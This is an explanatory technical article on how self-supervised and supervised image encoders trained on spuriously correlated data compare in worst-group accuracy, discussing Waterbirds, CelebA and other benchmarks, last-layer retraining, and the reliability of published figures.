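# Worst-group accuracy of self-supervised and supervised image encoders trained on the same spuriously correlated data

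## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, which a much simpler model can use to work out what the picture shows. There are two common ways to train an encoder. In supervised learning, the network learns to predict the label that comes with each training image. In self-supervised learning (SSL), the network learns without labels from a task based on the images themselves, such as giving similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph.

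Problems arise when the training images contain a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that goes with the class in the training data but does not define it. The standard test case is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made it by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. A network could therefore classify 95% of the training set correctly from the background alone.

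Supervised training encourages the network to use the water, because water predicts the label, but the remaining 5% of images also push it to use the bird. Self-supervised training has no label to favour either one. This leaves open which encoder loses more information about the bird when both are trained on the same biased images. Most experiments that compare the two directly date from 2022 to 2024, and their results conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

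### Features, groups and ordinary supervised training

The *core feature* is the property that defines the class in the downstream task, which is the task the encoder will later be used for. In Waterbirds, the core feature is the type of bird. The *spurious feature* is a property that accompanies the core feature without defining the class, here the background. In SSL, the encoder trains without a downstream task, so which feature is core and which is spurious depends on the task it is later used for. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang et al., 2024) calls a feature spurious if it correlates strongly with the core feature in most training images but is of no use for the downstream task. If the task were to classify landscapes, the bird would be the spurious feature.

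A *group* $g=(y,a)$ is all the images that share a class $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 show a landbird on water. These two are the *minority groups*, whose pairings of class and spurious feature are rare in training.

Ordinary supervised training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

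$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the network gives the true class less probability. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight in the average. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds this way, starting from weights pretrained on other images. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Its training accuracy was 100% in every group, so it had fitted the rare images but had not learned enough from them to classify new ones reliably.

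To get a supervised encoder out of such a network, one removes the final linear layer, which does the classifying, and keeps the rest.

### How SimCLR and SimSiam train without labels

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR. It is a *contrastive* method, which pulls two altered views of one image together and pushes views of other images away. Each training step draws a batch of $N$ images and alters each of them twice at random, by cropping and resizing, distorting the colours and blurring. That gives $2N$ views. The encoder $f$ turns view $\tilde x_i$ into a representation, and a small extra network $g$, the projection head, turns the representation into a vector $z_i=g(f(\tilde x_i))$. If views $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, the loss for that pair is

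$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N}\mathbb{1}_{[k\neq i]}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The function $\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=u^{\top}v/(\|u\|\|v\|)$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a smaller value makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k\neq i]}$ equals 0 when $k=i$ and 1 otherwise, so the sum leaves out the comparison of a view with itself. The fraction behaves like the probability of picking $j$, out of the $2N-1$ other views, as the partner of $i$, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1. The total loss averages $\ell_{i,j}$ over all matching pairs in both orders. After training, $g$ is discarded and $f$ is kept.

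This formula doesn't use class labels, so SimCLR pushes apart two different waterbirds in a batch, just as it would a waterbird and a landbird.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, did away with the pushing. Their SimSiam is a *Siamese method without negatives*: it only pulls the two views of one image together. Both views pass through the same encoder and projection head, which gives $z_1$ and $z_2$. A further small network $h$, the predictor, then produces $p_1=h(z_1)$ and $p_2=h(z_2)$. The loss for the image is

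$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\,\mathcal{D}(p_1,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_2))+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{D}(p_2,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_1)),\qquad \mathcal{D}(p,z)=-\frac{p}{\|p\|}\cdot\frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is negative cosine similarity, so the lowest possible loss is −1. An encoder can reach it by giving every image the same output. Researchers call this collapse, and it makes the encoder useless. SimSiam prevents collapse with the stop-gradient operation, $\mathrm{stopgrad}$, which treats its argument as a constant. In the first term, a training step can therefore improve the prediction $p_1$ but cannot change the target $z_2$. When Chen and He removed the operation and changed nothing else, the loss quickly fell to −1. A linear classifier on the resulting encoder scored 0.1% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which is chance level for its 1,000 classes. With the operation in place, it scored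 67.7%. Removing the predictor also reduced the score to 0.1%.

Hamidieh and colleagues use SimSiam for most of their experiments because it works with small batches and small datasets, and they also report results for SimCLR. They use SimSiam's image augmentations without the colour distortion.

### From biased images to a test score

Their procedure is the clearest version of the comparison, and it goes like this:

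1. Train one encoder with labels and another without, on the same biased training split.
2. Freeze both encoders, so that nothing later on can change them.
3. Fit a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that takes the encoder's outputs as its inputs, on labelled data in which all groups have equal size.
4. Run encoder and probe on the test split and compute the accuracy separately for each group.

In step 1, Hamidieh and colleagues' encoder starts from random weights, unlike the ERM network described earlier, so any information it has about birds comes from the biased images. They use a ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50, for every dataset but one. They call the comparison unfair because the supervised encoder has had all the training labels and the self-supervised one none. That is a fair objection when asking which method does more with a given number of labels, but it matters less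 when asking what information each encoder has kept.

The data in step 3 are the *balanced probe set*. Hamidieh and colleagues make theirs by discarding images from the larger groups. They balance the set because a probe fitted on the biased split would rely on the background even if the encoder provided a good bird feature, and the score would then mix errors caused by the encoder with errors caused by the probe. A balanced probe can still add some errors. For a supervised encoder, step 3 amounts to *last-layer retraining*, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* as a remedy for biased classifiers.

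Balancing the Waterbirds training split by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of its 4,795 images. That isn't many for a classifier with hundreds of inputs.

The learning rate and regularisation strength can also affect worst-group accuracy, sometimes by more than the effect under study. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, found that poor choices lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 70%, even within carefully chosen ranges. A comparison therefore needs to use the same rule to select these settings for both encoders. Hamidieh and colleagues keep the rule fixed and vary only the pretraining.

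The word "balanced" causes a good deal of confusion here, because it may describe the images that fit the probe or the images that test it. A balanced probe set does not imply a balanced test set. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the group sizes for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
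| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA: woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA: man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA: woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA: man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

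In the Waterbirds validation and test splits, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds so that the rare groups would have enough images for a reliable score. The four groups still differ in size because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to 1. CelebA consists of real portraits, so nobody could produce more images of the rare group, and its test split is about as imbalanced as its training split.

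Two papers also misreport the composition of Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues assign the training-set sizes to the wrong groups, listing the 3,498 landbirds on land as waterbirds on water. Joshi and colleagues list the test split as 95:5, which matches the training split but not the test split.

A lopsided test split makes the measured accuracy noisy in small groups, though it does not distort the accuracy within any one group. If the true accuracy on blond men is 80%, a sample of 180 images gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. At the same accuracy, the 642 test images of waterbirds on land give a standard error of about 1.6 points.

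### The five benchmarks

Hamidieh and colleagues run the comparison on five datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA, the class is blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is gender. The correlation is structured differently from the one in Waterbirds. Only 2% of the men in the training split are blond, so being a man strongly predicts the class. Being a woman predicts it only weakly, because about three quarters of the women are not blond either. Blond men are the only rare group.

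*Colored MNIST* is synthetic. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) took grey images of handwritten digits, put 0–4 in one class and 5–9 in the other, and coloured each digit red or green so that colour correlated with class. They also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no classifier that uses shape alone can be expected to exceed 75% accuracy. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the same design, with colour matching the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of a second, and only 10% of the test set, so colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. Hamidieh and colleagues leave out the label flips, which changes the problem a lot because the digit then always determines the class. They don't report group counts for their version.

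*MetaShift* uses ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, with the cats more often indoors and the dogs more often outdoors. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 2,276 training, 349 validation and 874 test images. The largest training group has 789 images and the smallest 196. The smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training split, compared with 1.2% in Waterbirds, so the imbalance is much milder. The difficulty is that 2,276 photographs are very few for training an encoder from random weights. The paper classifies MetaShift as a case of spurious correlation only, but finds that Waterbirds also has imbalances between classes and between backgrounds.

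*Spurious CIFAR-10* starts from small photographs in ten classes. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, drew lines across the photographs in ten colour configurations, one for each class. In one of their experiments, images whose lines match the class outnumber the others by 10 to 1. Hamidieh and colleagues publish no group counts for this dataset either. Ten classes and ten configurations allow up to 100 groups. Because each group's measured accuracy is noisy, the worst-group score will usually be lower with 100 groups than with four, even if the encoder is equally accurate on every group.

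Some of these benchmarks are old and small, but researchers still use them. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) uses Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift splits of the same sizes.

### Average, worst group, gap and difference

Let $A_g$ be the share of test images in group $g$ that the classifier gets right. *Worst-group accuracy* is the smallest of these, and *average accuracy* is a weighted mean of them:

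$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min_{g}A_g,\qquad \mathrm{Avg}=\sum_{g}w_g A_g,\qquad \sum_g w_g=1$$

The weights $w_g$ differ between papers. Sagawa and colleagues, and later Joshi and colleagues, weight each group by its share of the *training* split, so the average estimates accuracy on new data with the same bias as the training split. Yang and colleagues count every test image once, which weights each group by its share of the *test* split. They also report an "adjusted accuracy", which weights all groups equally.

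On Waterbirds, average accuracy depends heavily on whether groups are weighted by their share of the training set or the test set. A classifier that gets every majority-group image right and every minority-group image wrong has an average accuracy of (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795, or 95%, with training weights, but (2,255 + 642) / 5,794, or 50%, with test weights. Averages from two papers therefore shouldn't be compared without checking which weights each used. Worst-group accuracy, 0% here, does not depend on the weights.

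Two further quantities come from these. The *within-model gap* is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy for one model. For the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues it is 97.3 − 60.0 = 37.3 points. Joshi and colleagues subtract the other way round and call the result "disparity", so their figures are negative where the gap is positive. The *between-model difference* compares the two encoders:

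$$\Delta=\mathrm{WGA}_{\text{supervised}}-\mathrm{WGA}_{\text{self-supervised}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the supervised encoder has higher worst-group accuracy than the self-supervised one. The worst group may differ between the two encoders.

An extreme case shows why the gap and the difference, which are easy to confuse, should be kept separate. Suppose an encoder stores the background of each Waterbirds image but nothing about the bird.

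The first case is a probe fitted on the biased training split, which has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds against land backgrounds, and 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds against water backgrounds. The best rule available is "land means landbird, water means waterbird". On the test split, this rule scores close to 100% on both majority groups and close to 0% on both minority groups. The average is about 95% with training weights, but the within-model gap is also about 95 percentage points, which makes the failure obvious.

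Now fit a probe for the same encoder on a balanced probe set. Each background goes with each bird equally often, so the probe has nothing to go on and gives every image a probability of one half. Its answers amount to coin tosses, and the expected score is 50% on every group. The average is 50%, the worst group is 50%, and the gap is zero. (A probe that broke every tie in favour of the same class would score 100% on that class and 0% on the other. With a real encoder, small irrelevant differences between backgrounds tip the answers both ways, so the group scores scatter around 50% and the lowest will tend to fall slightly below it.)

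The core feature is still absent, but the gap is gone. A second encoder that keeps most of the information about the bird might score 90% on average and 75% on its worst group. Its 15-point gap makes it look worse than the first encoder, which has no information about the bird. Worst-group accuracy ranks the two correctly, at 75% against 50%. That accuracy also needs to be compared with chance, which is 50% for the four two-class benchmarks and 10% for Spurious CIFAR-10.

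## What does a supervised encoder keep when its training data are biased?

Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network classified only 60.0% of its worst Waterbirds group correctly. Its encoder may never have learned what distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, or it may have learned this but the final linear layer gives the background too much weight.

An encoder trained with bird labels still keeps information about the background. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, froze encoders trained with bird labels and fitted a linear classifier to predict the background. With an encoder trained without augmentation, the classifier scored 91.4% on its worst group. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with five classes of digits and five colours. They estimated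 the mutual information between the representation and the colour, which measures how much one reveals about the other. As they strengthened the correlation between colour and class, the representation contained more information about the colour and less about the digit.

So supervised encoders represent the spurious feature. The claim to test is that they also keep the core feature in a form a linear layer can use.

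### Waterbirds with the background removed

Kirichenko and colleagues made four versions of the Waterbirds training set and trained a ResNet-50 on each, starting from ImageNet weights. They tested every network twice, once on ordinary test images and once on the same birds against plain grey. The grey images can't be grouped by background, so their worst group is the kind of bird with the lower accuracy.

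| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% (no minority groups) | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Removing the background raises the worst-group accuracy of the usual 95% network by 20 points, to within one point of the network trained on balanced data. The network trained without any minority-group images gains more than 55 points. Both networks can therefore tell the birds apart, but when the background is present, their predictions often follow it instead of the bird.

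The network in the last row saw no landscapes during its Waterbirds training, so it cannot have learned from that training that water goes with waterbirds. It still does about as badly on ordinary images as the 95% network, so some of the poor performance may come from unfamiliar scenery.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the class and the bird the spurious feature. With a 95% correlation between the two, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on images with the birds removed. Birds can therefore mislead a network trained to classify backgrounds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are simply biased towards backgrounds.

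The last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, which is then converted into a probability. They found that the logit for a complete image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the waterbird logit and the forest behind it subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as a landbird. If the last layer gave the forest half the weight, the total would be +0.5 and the classification would be correct, with no change to the encoder.

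### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining makes that kind of correction. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version *deep feature reweighting*. They fit a logistic regression as the new layer on a balanced set of held-out images, using a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. The penalty matters for Waterbirds because there are only about 500 balanced images to fit weights for 2,048 encoder outputs. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

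This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by group size in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. That drop is expected, because the background helps with images that share the training bias.

Izmailov and colleagues compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the whole network to minimise the loss on the worst group, using group labels. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, against 68.8% for ERM. After they refitted both last layers on balanced data, ERM had 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%, so nearly all of group DRO's advantage lay in its last layer rather than in its encoder.

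The idea is slightly older than deep feature reweighting. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) examined why large networks that fit all their training data can do worse on rare groups, even when training gives those groups extra weight. Menon, Rawat and Kumar replied in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* (2021) that, with corrections made after training, larger networks can improve both average and worst-group performance.

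Menon and colleagues tried two corrections. The first froze the encoder and refit the classification layer, for instance after discarding images from the dominant groups. The second kept the whole network fixed and changed only the score threshold between the two classes, using a separate threshold for each value of the spurious feature, such as the image background. Both were competitive with methods that change the training itself. The threshold result is more surprising because it requires the original scores to separate the classes reasonably well within each background. However, this method requires knowing the background of every test image.

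### Dominoes: encoders that start from random weights

All the Waterbirds networks above started with ImageNet weights, which is a serious complication. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided it by training a small ResNet-20 from random weights on the Dominoes datasets. Each image in these datasets has one picture above another. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognise and serves as the spurious feature. The bottom picture defines the class and, depending on the dataset, shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top digit matches the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

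One test replaced the top half of each image with black. A black square looks more like a 1 than a 0, so this test isn't quite neutral, and Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier on the frozen encoder using balanced data. With 95% and 99% correlation, this classifier's worst-group accuracy almost matched that of a network trained and tested without the top digits, in all three versions. At 100% correlation, the original networks scored 0% on their worst group, but the refitted classifier still did well on digits and clothes, though not on cars and trucks.

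As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained encoders on the top digits alone, then fitted a linear classifier to recognise the bottom halves. It scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. A high score alone therefore does not show that an encoder learned the core feature from the biased data, because an encoder that has never seen a coat or a dress can still support a classifier that tells them apart most of the time.

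The encoders trained with 95% and 99% correlation beat this control in every version. At 100% correlation, only the digit encoder beat it, with about 99% against the control's 92%.

Colored MNIST shows the decline in finer steps. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same five-class design as Zhang and colleagues, with a small convolutional network:

| Images whose colour matches the class | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, last layer refitted |
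|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

For comparison, ERM reached 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated. As the correlation rises from 80% to 95%, the ordinary classifier loses 44 points and the refitted one about 2. This fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding that colour increasingly dominates the representation, with the digit taking up a smaller part of it but staying available to a linear layer. I would put little weight on the 77.3% at perfect correlation, because even a linear classifier on raw pixels gets most digits right.

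### Why a few minority images matter so much

A network that uses only the background misclassifies every waterbird on land. The background cannot fix those errors, so the supervised loss can fall further only if the network learns to use something else, such as the bird.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, worked out how strong this pressure is in a simplified model with two equally common classes. Let $\lambda$ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the class. A network that knows only this feature does best by giving the matching class a probability of $\lambda$. Under logistic loss, each example then pulls on the core feature's weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives the wrong class. That probability is $1-\lambda$ for a majority example and $\lambda$ for a minority example. Weighting each by its share of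 the data gives

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\lambda=2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

With no correlation, $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and the sum is $\tfrac12$. Relative to that case, the training signal for the core feature is therefore

$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2}=4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

At 95% correlation this is 0.19, so the core feature gets about a fifth of the signal it would otherwise have. The two terms in the sum are equal, so the 5% of examples in the minority supply half of the remaining signal. At 99% correlation the signal is 0.04, and at 100% it is zero because the spurious feature predicts every label and leaves no errors to correct.

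A weak signal may still be enough for a network to learn the core feature. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which used artificial binary data and an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the network eventually learned it perfectly even at 99% correlation, but took much longer. On Waterbirds, a network can memorise the few waterbirds on land instead of learning what waterbirds look like, so the delay does more harm there.

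The same experiments suggest why refitting works. Different neurons represented the core and spurious features, and under strong correlation the neurons for the spurious feature remained after the network had learned the core one. Refitting the last layer on balanced data mainly reduced the weights on those neurons. Self-supervised training lacks the labels on minority images that encourage a supervised encoder to learn features of the bird.

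Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from encoder training and used those images only to refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was still 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA, which seems to contradict the argument.

For CelebA, the contradiction disappears because the women include both hair colours even without the blond men. Gender can't distinguish blond women from other women, so representing hair colour still lowers the loss. In Waterbirds, however, removing both minority groups makes the correlation perfect, so the encoder's information about birds must come from another source.

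### How much of this did ImageNet teach?

Most of the encoder's useful features on Waterbirds appear to come from ImageNet pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that had never seen the Waterbirds training set and fitted only a new last layer on balanced data. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the encoder was first trained on Waterbirds. With ConvNeXt Large, a larger network pretrained on the bigger ImageNet-22k collection, training on Waterbirds raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Many of the Waterbirds species are themselves classes in ImageNet-22k. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning, especially after large-scale pretraining.

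The grey-background test and the gain from refitting show that fine-tuning on biased data does not destroy the bird features an encoder already has. The main limit of this Waterbirds evidence is that it shows much less about whether an encoder could learn those features from the biased data. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights, the refitted worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 53.9%, barely above chance.

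CelebA gives better evidence that most of what the last layer needs can come from the biased data, at least when there are more than 160,000 images. An ImageNet encoder reached 73.1% worst-group accuracy without fine-tuning and 88.3% after fine-tuning on the biased portraits. An encoder trained on those portraits from random weights reached 85.0%.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, give further evidence that supervised training adds something useful. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on some of the domains in a dataset, such as photographs and drawings, then froze everything but the last layer, which they retrained with access to labelled images from the test domain. This beat the best existing methods, which had no access to those images, by roughly 10 to 15 points. More tellingly, it usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the domains,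 though it fell about 5 points short on a few.

The same procedure did not work reliably on pretrained encoders that had not been fine-tuned, so the fine-tuning contributed to its success. But these results concern a change of domain, which is a different problem from a spurious correlation, and they do not measure worst-group accuracy.

### When refitting is not enough

Refitting the last layer needs balanced data as well as a good encoder. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examined why some earlier studies had reported gains even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. The experiments varied the ratio of minority to majority images separately for the network and for the refitted layer. Refitting generally helped only when its data were better balanced than the network's training data, and it could do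 harm when they were less balanced. Worst-group accuracy after refitting at a given ratio tended to follow that of a whole network trained at the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds. This supports the view that the biased encoder had kept the core feature, but these networks also started from pretrained weights.

Balanced data does not always solve the problem either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied deep feature reweighting to medical images and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Qiu and colleagues' analysis suggests a possible cause. In a small network, neurons devoted to the spurious feature take up capacity, so the network may never learn the core feature.

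The more recent proposals mostly concern how the last layer uses the encoder's features. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study how much extra weight to give some errors when refitting that layer. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes whitening the representation first, which makes its coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) applies attention, a learned weighting, slightly earlier to change how a trained convolutional network combines its features. This could help where the usual averaging over an image mixes the features of a small bird with those of a large background before they reach the last layer.

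## How large is the difference when both encoders start from scratch?

Hamidieh and colleagues published the most direct comparison at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Both encoders start from random weights and train on the same biased images, so neither can get the core feature from ImageNet. After fitting a linear probe on a balanced probe set, they found these worst-group accuracies for SimSiam and for supervised training:

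| Dataset | Chance | SimSiam | Supervised | Between-model difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 50% | 77.5% | 81.7% | +4.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 50% | 80.7% | 94.9% | +14.2 |
| MetaShift | 50% | 42.3% | 83.5% | +41.2 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 10% | 43.4% | 79.6% | +36.2 |
| Waterbirds | 50% | 48.3% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

The supervised encoder does better on four of the five datasets, but its lead ranges from 4 to 41 points, which is too wide a range for an average to mean much. (Another table in the same paper gives SimSiam 75.4% on Colored MNIST. That figure belongs to an encoder trained on resampled images, and 80.7% is the one for the original data.)

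### What each difference is worth

The 4.2-point difference on CelebA is small enough to be noise. If the worst group is blond men, the test split has 180 of them, so the difference is seven or eight images. Its standard error is also about 4 points if the two scores are treated as independent. CelebA has 162,770 training images, by far the most of the datasets whose size is known, so SimSiam has the best chance to learn there. The near-tie on CelebA is therefore some evidence against a large general disadvantage for self-supervised encoders.

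Colored MNIST gives the clearest evidence in favour of the supervised encoder. Both encoders score far above chance, so their scores reflect how much each has learned about the digits. SimSiam misclassifies 19.3% of its worst group, nearly four times the supervised encoder's 5.1%.

On Spurious CIFAR-10, SimSiam's 43.4% is also well above the 10% chance level. Some of the 36-point difference probably has little to do with the coloured lines. The ten classes aren't equally hard, so an encoder that is worse at recognising objects in general will score low on its hardest class, and therefore on worst-group accuracy, whatever the lines look like.

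MetaShift has the largest difference and is the hardest to interpret. SimSiam's 42.3% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the comparison is between a working encoder and one that has failed on at least one group. The supervised figure is also surprisingly high. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies on MetaShift of 61.3% for ordinary supervised training and 72.8% for last-layer retraining, both with networks that start from ImageNet weights. A ResNet trained from random weights on a couple of thousand photographs would not normally beat both. Different papers use different versions of MetaShift, which may explain the high figure, but Hamidieh and colleagues give neither their group counts nor their supervised training settings, so this is hard to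 check.

### A smaller gap with a worse encoder

SimSiam looks better on the within-model gap, the difference between average and worst-group accuracy, than it does in the table above. Its gap is smaller than the supervised encoder's on three of the five datasets. However, its worst-group accuracy is higher only on Waterbirds, so on at least two datasets it has a smaller gap but lower worst-group accuracy.

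This follows from the definitions. Writing $G$ for the within-model gap,

$$G_{\text{supervised}}-G_{\text{SimSiam}}=(\mathrm{Avg}_{\text{supervised}}-\mathrm{Avg}_{\text{SimSiam}})-\Delta$$

SimSiam has the smaller gap whenever the supervised encoder's lead in average accuracy is larger than its lead $\Delta$ on the worst group. An encoder that does poorly on every group can therefore have a small gap.

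Waterbirds is the extreme case. SimSiam's average accuracy there is 50.7%, so the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy is only 2.4 points. The supervised encoder could have a gap that small only if its average accuracy were 43.5% or lower, which is worse than guessing.

An early version of the study shows the same thing. It circulated in 2022 as a workshop paper, *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations*, and a conference listing carries nearly the same abstract under the title *Evaluating and Improving Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Spurious Correlations*. It tested SimSiam with a ResNet-18 on four of the datasets, again with a balanced probe set, and also fitted a second linear classifier to predict the spurious feature:

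| Dataset | Average, core feature | Worst group, core feature | Within-model gap | Average, spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 83.7% | 37.6% | 46.1 | 85.9% |
| MetaShift | 66.6% | 27.7% | 38.9 | 65.0% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 60.4% | 36.2% | 24.1 | 52.0% |
| Waterbirds | 56.2% | 48.0% | 8.1 | 87.4% |

Waterbirds has the smallest gap of the four even though its encoder does worst on the core feature relative to chance.

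The workshop paper concluded from the gaps that SimSiam's representations predict the spurious feature better than the core one. The last column supports this only for Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST the two features are almost equally easy to predict from the representations, on MetaShift the core feature is slightly easier, and on Spurious CIFAR-10 it is easier by 8 points.

The paper's estimates of mutual information are also inconclusive, and its linear classifiers are more reliable. For Colored MNIST, the paper reports almost no information about colour in the representation (0.00005), yet a linear classifier predicts the colour from that representation 86% of the time. With two equally common colours, that accuracy requires at least 0.4 bits.

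### How stable are the SimSiam scores?

The 2022 and 2024 versions of the study report different worst-group accuracies for SimSiam. The 2024 figure is higher on Colored MNIST (80.7%, up from 37.6%), MetaShift (42.3%, up from 27.7%) and Spurious CIFAR-10 (up 7 points), but hardly changed on Waterbirds.

SimSiam's score on Colored MNIST changed by 43 points between the older result and the 2024 table, three times the 14-point difference between SimSiam and supervised training in that table. Comparing the older SimSiam score with the 2024 supervised score would give a difference of 57 points. Some change in the data, the training or the probe must have affected the score more than the presence of labels does, and the size of the Colored MNIST difference is uncertain until someone identifies that change. The direction is more certain, because the supervised encoder's 94.9% is above both SimSiam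 scores.

Small test groups probably explain some of the instability. The workshop version has ten worst-group scores for Spurious CIFAR-10, including scores for modified encoders. Seven of the ten are exact multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the worst group has only 48 test images. With a group that size, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The workshop version also had no supervised scores in its results tables. It cited earlier work by Rosenfeld and colleagues and by Menon and colleagues for the claim that supervised encoders keep enough of the core feature. The 2024 comparison includes supervised scores, so I rely on it most here despite its problems.

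### Waterbirds: suppressed, or never learned?

Waterbirds is the only dataset where SimSiam does better than the supervised encoder, but both essentially fail on it. SimSiam's average accuracy of 50.7% and worst-group accuracy of 48.3% are what one would expect from random guessing, whose accuracy on the 642 waterbirds on land would have a standard error of 2 points.

The supervised encoder's 41.1% is more than four standard errors below 50%, so the chance selection of test images is unlikely to explain it. Its probe gets one group wrong systematically, and may be favouring one kind of bird or still relying on the background. SimSiam's 7-point lead therefore does not show that it kept more information about birds.

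The 2022 average of 56.2% looks a little better but may not mean much. Landbirds make up 78% of the standard test split, so if that average counts every test image once, a probe that guessed "landbird" more than half the time would exceed 50% without recognising any birds.

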